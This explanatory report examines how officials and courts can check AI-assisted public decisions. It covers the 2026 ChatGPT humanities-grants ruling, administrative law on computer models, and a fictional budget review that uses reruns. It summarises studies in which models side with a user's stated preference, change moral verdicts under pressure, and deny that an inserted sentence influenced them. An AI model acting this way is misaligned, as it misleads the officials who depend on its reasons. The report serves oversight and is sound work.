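The single advisers in these experiments were deliberately wrong half the time, which makes debate look better than it would against an ordinary, mostly reliable model. The questions also all had right answers, while a value tradeoff may have no false position for the other side to expose. But a debater can still point out an omission. A model told to argue for dialysis would almost certainly mention the four extra deaths, and the official would then know to ask about them. This use of debate seems promising, though none of these experiments measured it.

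The result could also depend on which side the models favour. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs than for positions that went against them. The judge in that study was another model, so people may react differently. But if a model leans towards the clinics, an official who listens to two copies of it debate may not hear both sides argued equally well.

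### A judge's working conditions

Judges can also be swayed by bad arguments and irrelevant details, but they work under conditions that make flaws easier to find. Officials who review AI recommendations usually don't work under those conditions, and the experiments have tested only some of them.

| Condition | Judge | Official | Did the experiments vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Works for neither side | Usually works for the department that bought the system | No |
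| Opposing parties | Each side attacks the other's case | Usually hears only from the model | Yes, and accuracy usually improved |
| Time | Often has weeks or months | May have minutes | Only indirectly |
| Few cases | Usually hears each case separately | May have to approve hundreds of similar ones | No |
| Published reasons | Usually has to explain a ruling | Often only approves or rejects | No |
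| Appeal | A higher court may reverse her | Varies between programmes | No |

Extra time probably helps only if people use it to think. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took much longer over the most extreme explanations but did not make better decisions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people accepted wrong advice less often when the system prompted them to deliberate, or when checking was more worthwhile for them. The prompts worked even though people liked those systems less, so a department that chooses a tool by staff preference may pick the wrong one. Training may not be enough, because Green cites studies in which people still relied too much on automation after being trained and explicitly told to verify it.

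Caseload matters because agencies often buy AI systems to save time. Nevada expected its referees to spend five minutes on each benefits ruling, while the debates and consultations in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend that benefits agencies have dedicated staff with the time and authority to overturn an AI system's decisions. They admit that research does not yet show which kind of oversight works best there, or what training the staff need.

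The duty to give reasons is harder to assess. Rahman and colleagues made everyone justify their final answer in writing, whether they had heard one adviser or two, so their experiment can't show whether writing helped. The Chinese judges who had to write reasons paid less attention to irrelevant information, but they had no AI advice. An official can also ask the model to write her justification, and then the duty would do little to make her think.

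Independence and the possibility of appeal might affect whether an official is willing to overrule an AI system, as well as whether she notices its bad reasons. If she overrules a system her managers chose and the result is bad, she may have to defend herself, but if she followed it she can blame the system. A judge does not depend on the agency for her job, and the losing party can often ask a higher court to look for her mistakes. Researchers could fairly easily test whether officials who expect an appeal reject more bad advice.

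Green would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, including evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. For the health department, this would mean testing its officials before relying on them, for example by giving them recommendations with a serious omission and counting how many they catch. The department could score the test without settling whether clinics or dialysis is the right choice, because it would know what it had left out.

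## What happened when courts examined decisions made with AI?

In April 2025, two American officials ended more than 1,400 federal humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after asking ChatGPT about many of them. Scholars and their associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unlawful. Her judgment describes in unusual detail how a government decision was made with a language model, because the scholars' lawyers obtained the prompt, the answers and sworn testimony from the people involved.

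### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Experts review each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chairperson decides. Congress told the agency to support, among other things, work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to scholars from underrepresented groups.

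In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff rated their grants by how closely they related to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over the review. Neither had experience in government or in judging humanities work.

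Fox looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI". He told ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and then giving an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

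ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's new pavilion to DEI because the pavilion would offer visitors an "inclusive and impactful experience". It flagged a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It summarised a project on the history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and added the hashtag "#DEI".

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him where the answers came from. McDonald replied that grants should continue if the rationale showed no real DEI component, but conceded that the decision was up to Fox and Cavanaugh. They rejected his advice and sent termination letters under his name. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived.

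When the scholars' lawyers later showed McDonald some of the reasons, he agreed that several did not make sense. For example, ChatGPT had said that a plan to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that this mischaracterised the grant. He also said he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

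### What the prompt decided

Much of the fault lay in the prompt, which asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI. The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its description, so "Yes" was arguably a correct answer. The words "at all" meant that almost any connection to DEI was enough for a grantee to lose its money. Fox set that threshold when he wrote the prompt, but a reviewer who looked only at ChatGPT's answers might blame the model for it.

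McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred what the officials wanted and supplied reasons that would please them. Fox could have tested this by also asking whether each grant had no connection with DEI, then checking whether the two sets of answers were consistent. The prompt also required the answer before the explanation. Unless the model reasoned silently first, it wrote "Yes" and then justified it, which is close to after-the-fact rationalisation.

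The 120-character limit at least made bad reasons easier to spot. Anyone who compared the reason about Roman law with the description of the grant could see within seconds that something had gone wrong. If Fox had asked for two pages on each grant, ChatGPT could have written a fluent essay on inclusion in whaling museums, and the weakness would have been harder to see. But short reasons help only if someone reads them critically. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether the reasons made sense, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

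### Twenty-seven documents

The grantees could not have spotted these faults from their termination letters, which did not include ChatGPT's reasons. One version said that the grants no longer suited the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda.

The record that the government first gave the court was no more informative. None of its 27 documents mentioned AI or explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. Without the material the officials had actually used, she could not apply the seatbelt case's test of whether they had examined the relevant data and explained their choice. She ordered the government to produce DOGE's documents as well as the agency's, and allowed the scholars' lawyers to question the officials under oath.

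The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. These documents and the testimony revealed for the first time that the officials had used ChatGPT. They also showed that Fox and Cavanaugh had never opened the grant applications, and that McDonald, whose name was on the letters, had not made the decision. Fox had told McDonald of "pressure from the top" to finish. Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

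The officials' own conversations were less well documented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* recounts the scholars' complaint that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had discussed government business on the private messaging app Signal without preserving the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his to delete themselves after a few days. Fox's spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answer for each grant, so the lawyers could examine ChatGPT's part in the decision more closely than some of the officials' conversations. The lawyers were lucky to have those answers, since Fox could easily have kept only the list of grants to end.

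### What the judge decided

McMahon did not rule that the decisions were arbitrary and capricious. She gave three other grounds:

- The officials violated the right to free speech by ending grants because of the views they thought the projects expressed.
- They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects that concerned particular races, religions, sexes and other groups.
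- DOGE had no authority over the grants, because Congress had given it none.

McMahon did not decide whether the grant cancellations were arbitrary, because of two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in 2025. The orders suggest that some Administrative Procedure Act challenges to grant cancellations belong in a different court, and some of the scholars had accepted that the orders appeared to rule out their arbitrariness claim. McMahon could give the scholars the same remedy on the other grounds.

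The judgment is therefore not a precedent for treating poor AI-generated reasons as arbitrary, although some of its findings would support that conclusion. For example, McMahon noted that Congress had made the culture of minority communities a reason to fund a project, whereas DOGE treated it as a reason to stop funding it. That looks very much like relying on a factor Congress did not intend an agency to consider, which is the first fault on Justice White's list.

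The decision would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had picked out only the grants that really did promote DEI and had given an excellent explanation for each. The officials would still have been punishing a viewpoint, and DOGE would still have had no power to act. A reviewer who examines only the quality of a model's reasons can miss both problems.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight how grants might relate to DEI. McMahon replied that for constitutional purposes there was no distinction between ChatGPT and the government. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ordered the government to rescind the terminations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which covers the companion case, the government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Second Circuit, the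 federal appeals court in New York, could still reverse her order.

### Twelve minutes per proposal

DOGE also proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, according to a document The Washington Post obtained in the summer of 2025. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, reports that AI would do the research, write the documents and analyse the public's comments, saving 93% of the working hours. A person would spend 12 minutes reviewing each proposal to remove a rule, and a hundredth of a second on each comment. The large number of proposals expected that autumn did not appear, but senior officials at the Department of Transportation later planned to have Google's Gemini draft new rules within minutes.

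Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, think that rules made this way would be easy to challenge. Language models can make up facts, lose track of a long record or agree too readily with whoever wrote the prompt. Each of these errors could lead to a fault on White's list, such as an explanation that contradicts the evidence. This argument depends on the model making a mistake in the rule under review. If a model drafts a rule with sound reasons and accurate evidence, a court that looks only at the document would find no error.

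Ascher and Lewis therefore add a second argument, that the Administrative Procedure Act requires people to deliberate. The Act allows an agency to issue a rule only after considering the relevant material, and they infer that Congress expected officials to think the problem through. They cite a court's warning that an agency may break the law if it relies on badly skewed staff summaries of public comments, and an AI summary could be skewed too. They also suggest that a model may be unable to question the premise of its instructions, whereas even an opinionated official can change her mind.

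The analysis is provisional, and this part of it is harder to enforce because judges seldom examine an official's thinking. The census case was a rare exception. The 12-minute figure would be useful evidence because it was written down in advance, but most agencies that rubber-stamp AI drafts will not state beforehand how little time they plan to spend on them.

### How courts treat computer models

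Agencies have relied on computer models for decades, for instance to predict pollution or the cost of a rule, and courts have worked out how to review them. As Ascher and Lewis explain, an agency must disclose the model's assumptions and method, and fully defend any part that critics challenge. It must also recognise the model's limits. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about coal-fired power stations, the federal appeals court in Washington insisted that responsibility for the policy stay with the agency "rather than the computer".

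The same court applied this approach in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a model to forecast how much fuel power stations in the eastern states would burn in 2007, and had based the stations' pollution limits on the forecast. The judges accepted the agency's choice of model. But power stations in some states were already burning more by 1998 than the model predicted for 2007, and the agency had not adequately explained why its forecast was still reasonable. The court sent the figures back to the agency, which kept them, explained them more fully and won in 2004.

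The judges found that fault without needing to understand the whole model, by comparing one of its outputs with a known fact and asking for an explanation. An official can check a language model's survival estimates in a similar way, by comparing them with what happened after earlier clinics opened.

Disclosing the assumptions is harder. Critics could look up and dispute the growth rates behind the fuel forecast, but no one can list the assumptions that lead a language model to rank clinics above dialysis. Ascher and Lewis would have the agency explain how it chose the model, what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it trusts them. Fox would have failed this test, since he did not know what ChatGPT meant by DEI. The audits Caputo proposes would give courts more evidence on how the agency checked the answers and why it trusts them.

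### Whose judgment is it?

In government purchasing, the law more explicitly requires a person to decide. The rules for competitive contracts let the responsible official use reports by other people, but the choice of winner must be her independent judgment, and she must document the reasons for any tradeoff. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* describes a hypothetical understaffed official who receives a fifty-page AI report comparing the bids, finds no obvious errors, and adopts it. A losing bidder then goes to court and asks why the winner's better technology was worth its higher price. The official can repeat the report's ratings, but she can't explain why the differences between the bids mattered.

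A long report may therefore be worse than a short one, because tables and precise scores can hide the fact that nobody made the judgment. Tillipman fears that the agency will work out its reasons only after the bidder sues. She does not want to ban the tools, and she accepts that officials already rely on human evaluators whose thinking they do not reconstruct. But an official can question those evaluators and ask them to reconsider, whereas the vendor's licence may prevent her from finding out how an AI system weighed the bids. Agencies should therefore buy only systems whose outputs:

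- give reasons that a person can read;
- follow the criteria the agency announced;
- link each conclusion to the relevant part of a bid;
- let the official question, change or reject them.

A system could meet all of these conditions and still give unfaithful reasons. Tillipman answers that the official must make the comparison herself. If she does, it matters less whether the model's reasons were faithful, because the court reviews her reasons.

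In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should review an agency's use of AI more strictly when Congress has left the agency more value choices, when AI does more than find or summarise information, and when people's rights or safety are at stake. Courts usually defer more to an agency with a broad mandate, but Orbea and Froude think a broad mandate should also bring a duty to take more care with AI. A judge would ask few questions about a model that helped draft a disclosure rule whose terms Congress had largely fixed, and many more about a model that helped decide where the government should house pregnant teenage migrants, which is one of their examples.

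Part of their argument is that AI cannot yet consider evidence and give reasons for a choice, which is too sweeping a claim about current models. A better argument for their conclusion is that courts defer to agencies on values because Congress gave the choice to the agency, so a judge has grounds to check that the agency made it. For the health board, this would mean a light check on a model that estimated staffing costs and a close check on one that ranked the clinics above dialysis.

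Summarising is harder to separate from deciding than Orbea and Froude suggest. If an AI summary of the public's comments left out the kidney patients' compromise, the board might never consider it, even though a person made the final choice. The minister in the Australian case about sacred land ran into this problem by relying on a summary that people had written.

### Rulings in Britain, Canada and Australia

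An English court has gone further than the American ones in reviewing how a public body checked its software. In *Bridges* (2020), Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers looked at each possible match before stopping anyone. The Court of Appeal held that the police had acted unlawfully, partly because their policies gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

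The court also found a breach of the equality duty, which requires British public bodies to properly consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. The police had never tried to find out whether their software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, as some facial-recognition systems do. There was no clear proof that it was biased, but the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias. Having officers check the matches was not enough, because people can make mistakes too and the duty concerned how the police assessed the system.

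The police lost on that point because they had failed to ask an obvious question about their tool. The judges could reach that result without deciding how to balance privacy against catching criminals, and they accepted the lower court's view that the police had struck a fair balance on the two occasions when Bridges was present. A health department could fail in the same way if it never tested whether its model's recommendations change with the patients' ethnic group.

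A Canadian judge showed much less interest in the tool. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian man challenged Canada's refusal to give him a work permit, objecting that the visa officer had used Chinook, a program that gathers information from applications for officers to read. The Federal Court ruled against him. It said that an officer had made the decision, and that it would judge the decision by its reasons and the record whether or not AI had played a part. This approach is sensible if the record is complete, but in the humanities case, a judge who had accepted the first 27 documents would not have known that AI had been used.

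Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person it should protect. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian tax official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer that one lump sum, including interest, would clear his debt. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a legally binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the rest of the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automation. If American courts adopted the majority's reasoning, an agency might be able to disown what its AI wrote whenever no official had thought about it. McMahon's approach avoids this danger, because she held the officials responsible for ChatGPT's answers even though they had barely read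 them.

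## How would the review of one AI recommendation proceed?

Courts usually examine an AI-assisted decision long after someone has acted on it. An official who reviews a recommendation before anyone acts on it can still rerun the model or send the question back. The following example and all its numbers, including the rerun results, are fictional.

A health authority has 12 million to spend. It could pay for a screening programme that would gain 900 healthy life-years, spread over 40,000 people. Or it could treat 60 severely ill patients, who would gain 300 life-years between them. A budget officer asks an AI model which to fund, and it recommends screening. Another official, the reviewer, decides whether the authority should act on that recommendation.

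### Before reading the answer

The reviewer writes down the mandate and the relevant factors before she opens the recommendation, because otherwise she would probably list whatever factors appear in it. Under its statute, the authority must improve health across the region within its budget, and consider total benefit, severity of illness and fairness. It may not consider its own staff's preferences.

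"Fairness" needs more care. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists maximising benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off as standard principles for allocating scarce medical resources, and here they conflict. Screening costs about 13,000 per life-year and treatment costs 40,000, but treatment gives each patient five years on average, while screening gives each person about eight days. The eight-day average is misleading because most people would gain nothing from screening and a few would gain years.

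If the list mentions only fairness, the model has to choose what fairness means. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested put justice above other values, but they most often took it to mean equal distribution rather than distribution by need. The reviewer therefore lists "priority to the severely ill" as a separate factor but does not specify its weight.

### The record

Next she collects the record of how the budget officer used the model, including the facts and instructions it was given, its settings, and any earlier messages in the conversation. She needs the instructions because they can affect the model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge everyday disputes under different instructions. When the instructions differed only in their placement, or in whether the explanation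 came before the verdict, the verdicts agreed just 67.6% of the time.

The record shows that the budget officer wrote at the end of the request that she was leaning towards screening. The recommendation does not mention this.

### The four faults

The recommendation is a page long. It compares 900 life-years with 300, acknowledges that the 60 patients are much sicker, and argues that the difference in total benefit is large enough to outweigh this. The reviewer checks the page for the four faults that Justice White listed in the seatbelt case:

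- It does not appear to rely on a factor that the mandate rules out.
- It discusses every factor on her list.
- Its figures match the authority's documents.
- Informed people could reasonably choose either option.

A court that looked only at the stated reasons would probably uphold a decision like this.

### Changing one fact at a time

The reviewer then reruns the request with a single change, 20 times for each version.

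| Only change to the request | Answers favouring treatment, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Options listed in the opposite order | 1 |
| Screening gains 400 life-years, not 900 | 14 |
| Officer leans towards treatment, not screening | 9 |

The result for 400 life-years is reassuring. Screening would still produce the larger total, so the model must be giving some weight to severity, which matches its explanation.

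The problem is in the last row, where the answer flipped nine times when only the officer's preference changed. The answers for treatment stress how ill the patients are and those for screening stress the total benefit, but none mentions the officer. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave a different answer on 4% to 13% of plain repeats, and even at 13%, nine or more flips would occur in only about one in 2,000 sets of 20.

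The recommendation fails review even if screening is the better choice. It depends partly on the officer's preference, which is outside the mandate, and relying on such a factor is the first fault on White's list. Nobody could have detected this by reading the recommendation alone. The stated reasons also cannot fully explain the answer, since the same facts led to both conclusions. And the authority consulted the model to get a view that did not depend on its officer's. If screening is better, the authority was lucky that this officer leaned towards it, because a colleague with the opposite preference would have had a 45% chance of getting a recommendation to fund treatment. The result doesn't count in favour of treatment either, because the nine answers for treatment have the same defect.

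Real models show the same weakness, usually to a lesser degree. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save. Adding one sentence, such as a statement of the user's preference, shifted the choices by 13 percentage points on average, while rerunning the same question shifted them by 1.1. A 13-point effect would produce only two or three flips in 20 reruns, which a reviewer could easily mistake for noise. She may need 100 reruns to be confident that a model is not following the officer.

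She should also test preferences in both directions. In the same experiment, 17.7% of the significant effects were reversals, where a sentence asking the model to favour one group made it favour the other. Asking the model what happened would not have helped much. In 78% of cases in a follow-up on a sample of these reversals and similar ones from a second test, the model identified the sentence but denied that it had mattered.

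Each rerun should start in a new session. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) had four models divide priority between two patients, then added a sentence about the patients' circumstances, for example that the one with slightly worse prospects cared for a relative. In half of 32 comparisons, the sentence had a significantly different effect depending on whether the model could see its earlier answer. When their earlier answer was visible, three models tended to move further towards the socially favoured patient, while the fourth tended to stick to what it had written. Gibson and colleagues suspect that models treat a repeated question as a sign that the new sentence should matter.

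### Objections

The authority publishes the recommendation and invites comments. The association that represents the 60 patients responds that the estimate of 900 life-years assumes 80% of people will attend screening, but only 60% attended the region's last programme. It adds that the patients have no other treatment available.

A good reply would reduce the estimate to 675 life-years, consider whether this changes the conclusion, and answer the patients' second point directly. The model could still recommend screening, since 675 is more than twice 300. A poor reply would switch to treatment only because someone had complained.

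Counting how often a model changes its position does not separate these two kinds of reply. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence. An existing test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, recorded the model switching sides in 25 of them. The researchers' own judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those.

On factual questions, even an objection without reasons can help. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one model could reply at length, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When it had to reply briefly, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve.

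Lee derives a simple rule from this. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, a challenge helps only when its initial accuracy is below:

c ÷ (c + k)

For the model above, this is about 76%. If it had been right more often than that, the challenge would have done more harm than good. Less encouragingly, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. The rule cannot apply to the choice between screening and treatment, because neither answer counts as correct.

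### Changing an answer about values

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 leading models on 240 short moral stories. They compared each model's second answer in conversations that were identical except for a line of pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 25, but Claude Opus 5's did not move. A mild challenge that named no alternative had little effect on GPT-5 mini but moved Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts by 22 points. A model whose answers hold steady under one kind of pressure may therefore change them under another. The effects were also about 40 points larger when a model's answers were already divided, as they may well be on a hard budget choice.

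Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, which let them see why the models changed their answers. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and usually ended with the right answer, while Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing any work. The reviewer can likewise check whether the model works out the effect of lower attendance. If it changes its recommendation after the patients' comment without doing so, the attendance figures probably weren't the reason.

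In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether nine mostly older models could tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. They told the models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, the models followed helpful pressure more often than misleading pressure (40% against 32%), but on moral questions they followed each kind about 37% of the time. The moral result is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only half the time, which is what guessing would produce. The labels "helpful" and "misleading" may therefore have had little to do with the models' own judgments on those questions.

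The patients gave reasons, so experiments with real arguments are more relevant to their case. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a factual question correctly. The models abandoned the right answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. They did so more often when told that they had written the argument themselves.

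Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models mark their views on moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one four or more points away. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were explained little of this gap. A model that strongly favours screening might therefore discount the patients' case, however good the argument, because it is far from the model's own view.

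Developers can train models to resist pressure, but this can also make them resist evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to keep its correct answers when users pushed back. On fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes when shown evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced this problem but did not remove it. Asking a model to reason first is also an unreliable remedy, because on subjective questions written reasoning tends to make models change their answers more after a challenge (*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, 2026).

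### Sending it back

A court sends a decision back to the same agency, which remembers its first answer and has a reason to defend it. The reviewer can avoid this problem by asking the model the corrected question in a new session. She records the defect for the authority's files, deletes the officer's remark and corrects the attendance figure. She then adds arguments from the patients and from people who support screening, without saying who made them.

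She includes both sides because one-sided pressure is risky. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that a group of models that agreed on a wrong answer misled another model much more effectively than a group that agreed on the right answer corrected it. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a unanimous wrong group caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a divided one, and no check made after a change reliably separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. A 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi, described by Nikeghbal and colleagues, also supports a side-by-side comparison. Models often gave in to a counter-argument during a conversation even though they could pick the correct response when they saw both together.

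The reviewer also runs a control version that replaces all the arguments with a bare statement that some people disagree. If the answers change just as much, the model is reacting to the disagreement and not to the arguments.

In the control version, one of 20 answers favours treatment. With the arguments included, eight do and 12 favour screening. The arguments seem to have made a difference, but the model now gives no stable recommendation. The reviewer has three possible results to choose from:

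- **Accept** the recommendation if its reasons pass, changes that should not matter leave it alone, and the authority has allowed officials to rely on the model for this type of decision.
- **Return** it with the defect named if someone can correct the defect, such as a wrong figure or an improper remark in the request.
- **Pass it to a human decision** if the defect remains after a return, or if the model divides on the same facts.

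She returned the first recommendation but passes this one to the authority's board. The board has to decide whether 375 additional life-years justify leaving 60 severely ill patients without a treatment that would give them five years each. It can use the best arguments from both sets of answers, but it should not treat the 12-to-eight split as a vote.

Before she starts, the reviewer should limit how many times she can return a recommendation to the model. A model can produce a new answer in seconds, so a reviewer who wanted treatment could keep finding defects until the model recommended it. One return is probably enough for most decisions.

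### Like cases

Suppose the board chooses screening and explains that a larger total benefit outweighs severity when the difference is at least 300 life-years. A month later, a neighbouring district asks the model about a similar choice. The authority would expect the same result unless one of the listed factors differs. A reviewer who reads only the new recommendation cannot check whether it is consistent with the earlier decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each answer can seem coherent by itself, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares several.

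She can test for it by changing details that should not matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed only 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within ordinary noise, while retelling the same dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%. One district may send a health authority the patients' own letters while another sends a summary by its staff, so the reviewer should test the case from both points of view.

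Models can be much less consistent when they have to apply a stated principle. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models often struggled to apply a single moral framework to closely related cases, with inconsistency reaching 78% in the most extreme setting. The paper used only a few scenarios, so this figure is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of how inconsistent models would be in budget decisions. Including the board's rule in the instructions may help, but the reviewer still has to check that the model follows it.

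Similar explanations are poor evidence of consistent treatment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that each model it tested used nearly the same style of moral reasoning in six very different dilemmas. So two districts could receive matching paragraphs about balancing benefit and severity but opposite recommendations.

A model could also treat every district alike by ignoring severity. Training for stability can have side effects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became more decisive after training on moral argument, but accepted the user's framing 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

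### Five hundred recommendations a week

The review of the screening decision took 120 reruns, a round of public comments and a board meeting. An authority that receives 500 recommendations a week cannot do this for all of them. Suppose that 4% are defective, which makes 20 a week, and that the reviewer checks 25 at random. If she recognises a share *r* of the defects she sees, her chance of finding at least one is about:

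1 − (1 − 0.04 × r)²⁵

The chance is 64% if she recognises every defect and 51% if she recognises 70% of them. Even 70% may be optimistic, since people managed 47.5% on the law school entrance questions. At that rate, the chance would be 38%.

A weekly sample of 25 contains one defective recommendation on average, so about 19 of the 20 defective ones go through unchecked. Random checks are therefore better for discovering that a system has a problem than for stopping individual mistakes. Over four weeks, a reviewer who recognises 70% of defects has a 94% chance of finding at least one. To do about as well in a single week, she would have to check roughly 100 recommendations.

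Software could run the simpler tests on all 500 recommendations. It could change the officer's stated preference or the order of the options, and send the recommendation to a person if it changed. Karvonen and colleagues spent one or two dollars on each investigation of 5 to 15 experiments. At that price, the tests would cost $500 to $1,000 a week, though long budget documents would raise that figure. Cheaper investigator models did successful work for less than a tenth of the price.

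The authority would still need random checks by people. None of the reruns in the screening case revealed that the attendance estimate was too high. The patients' association noticed because it knew how many people had attended the last programme.
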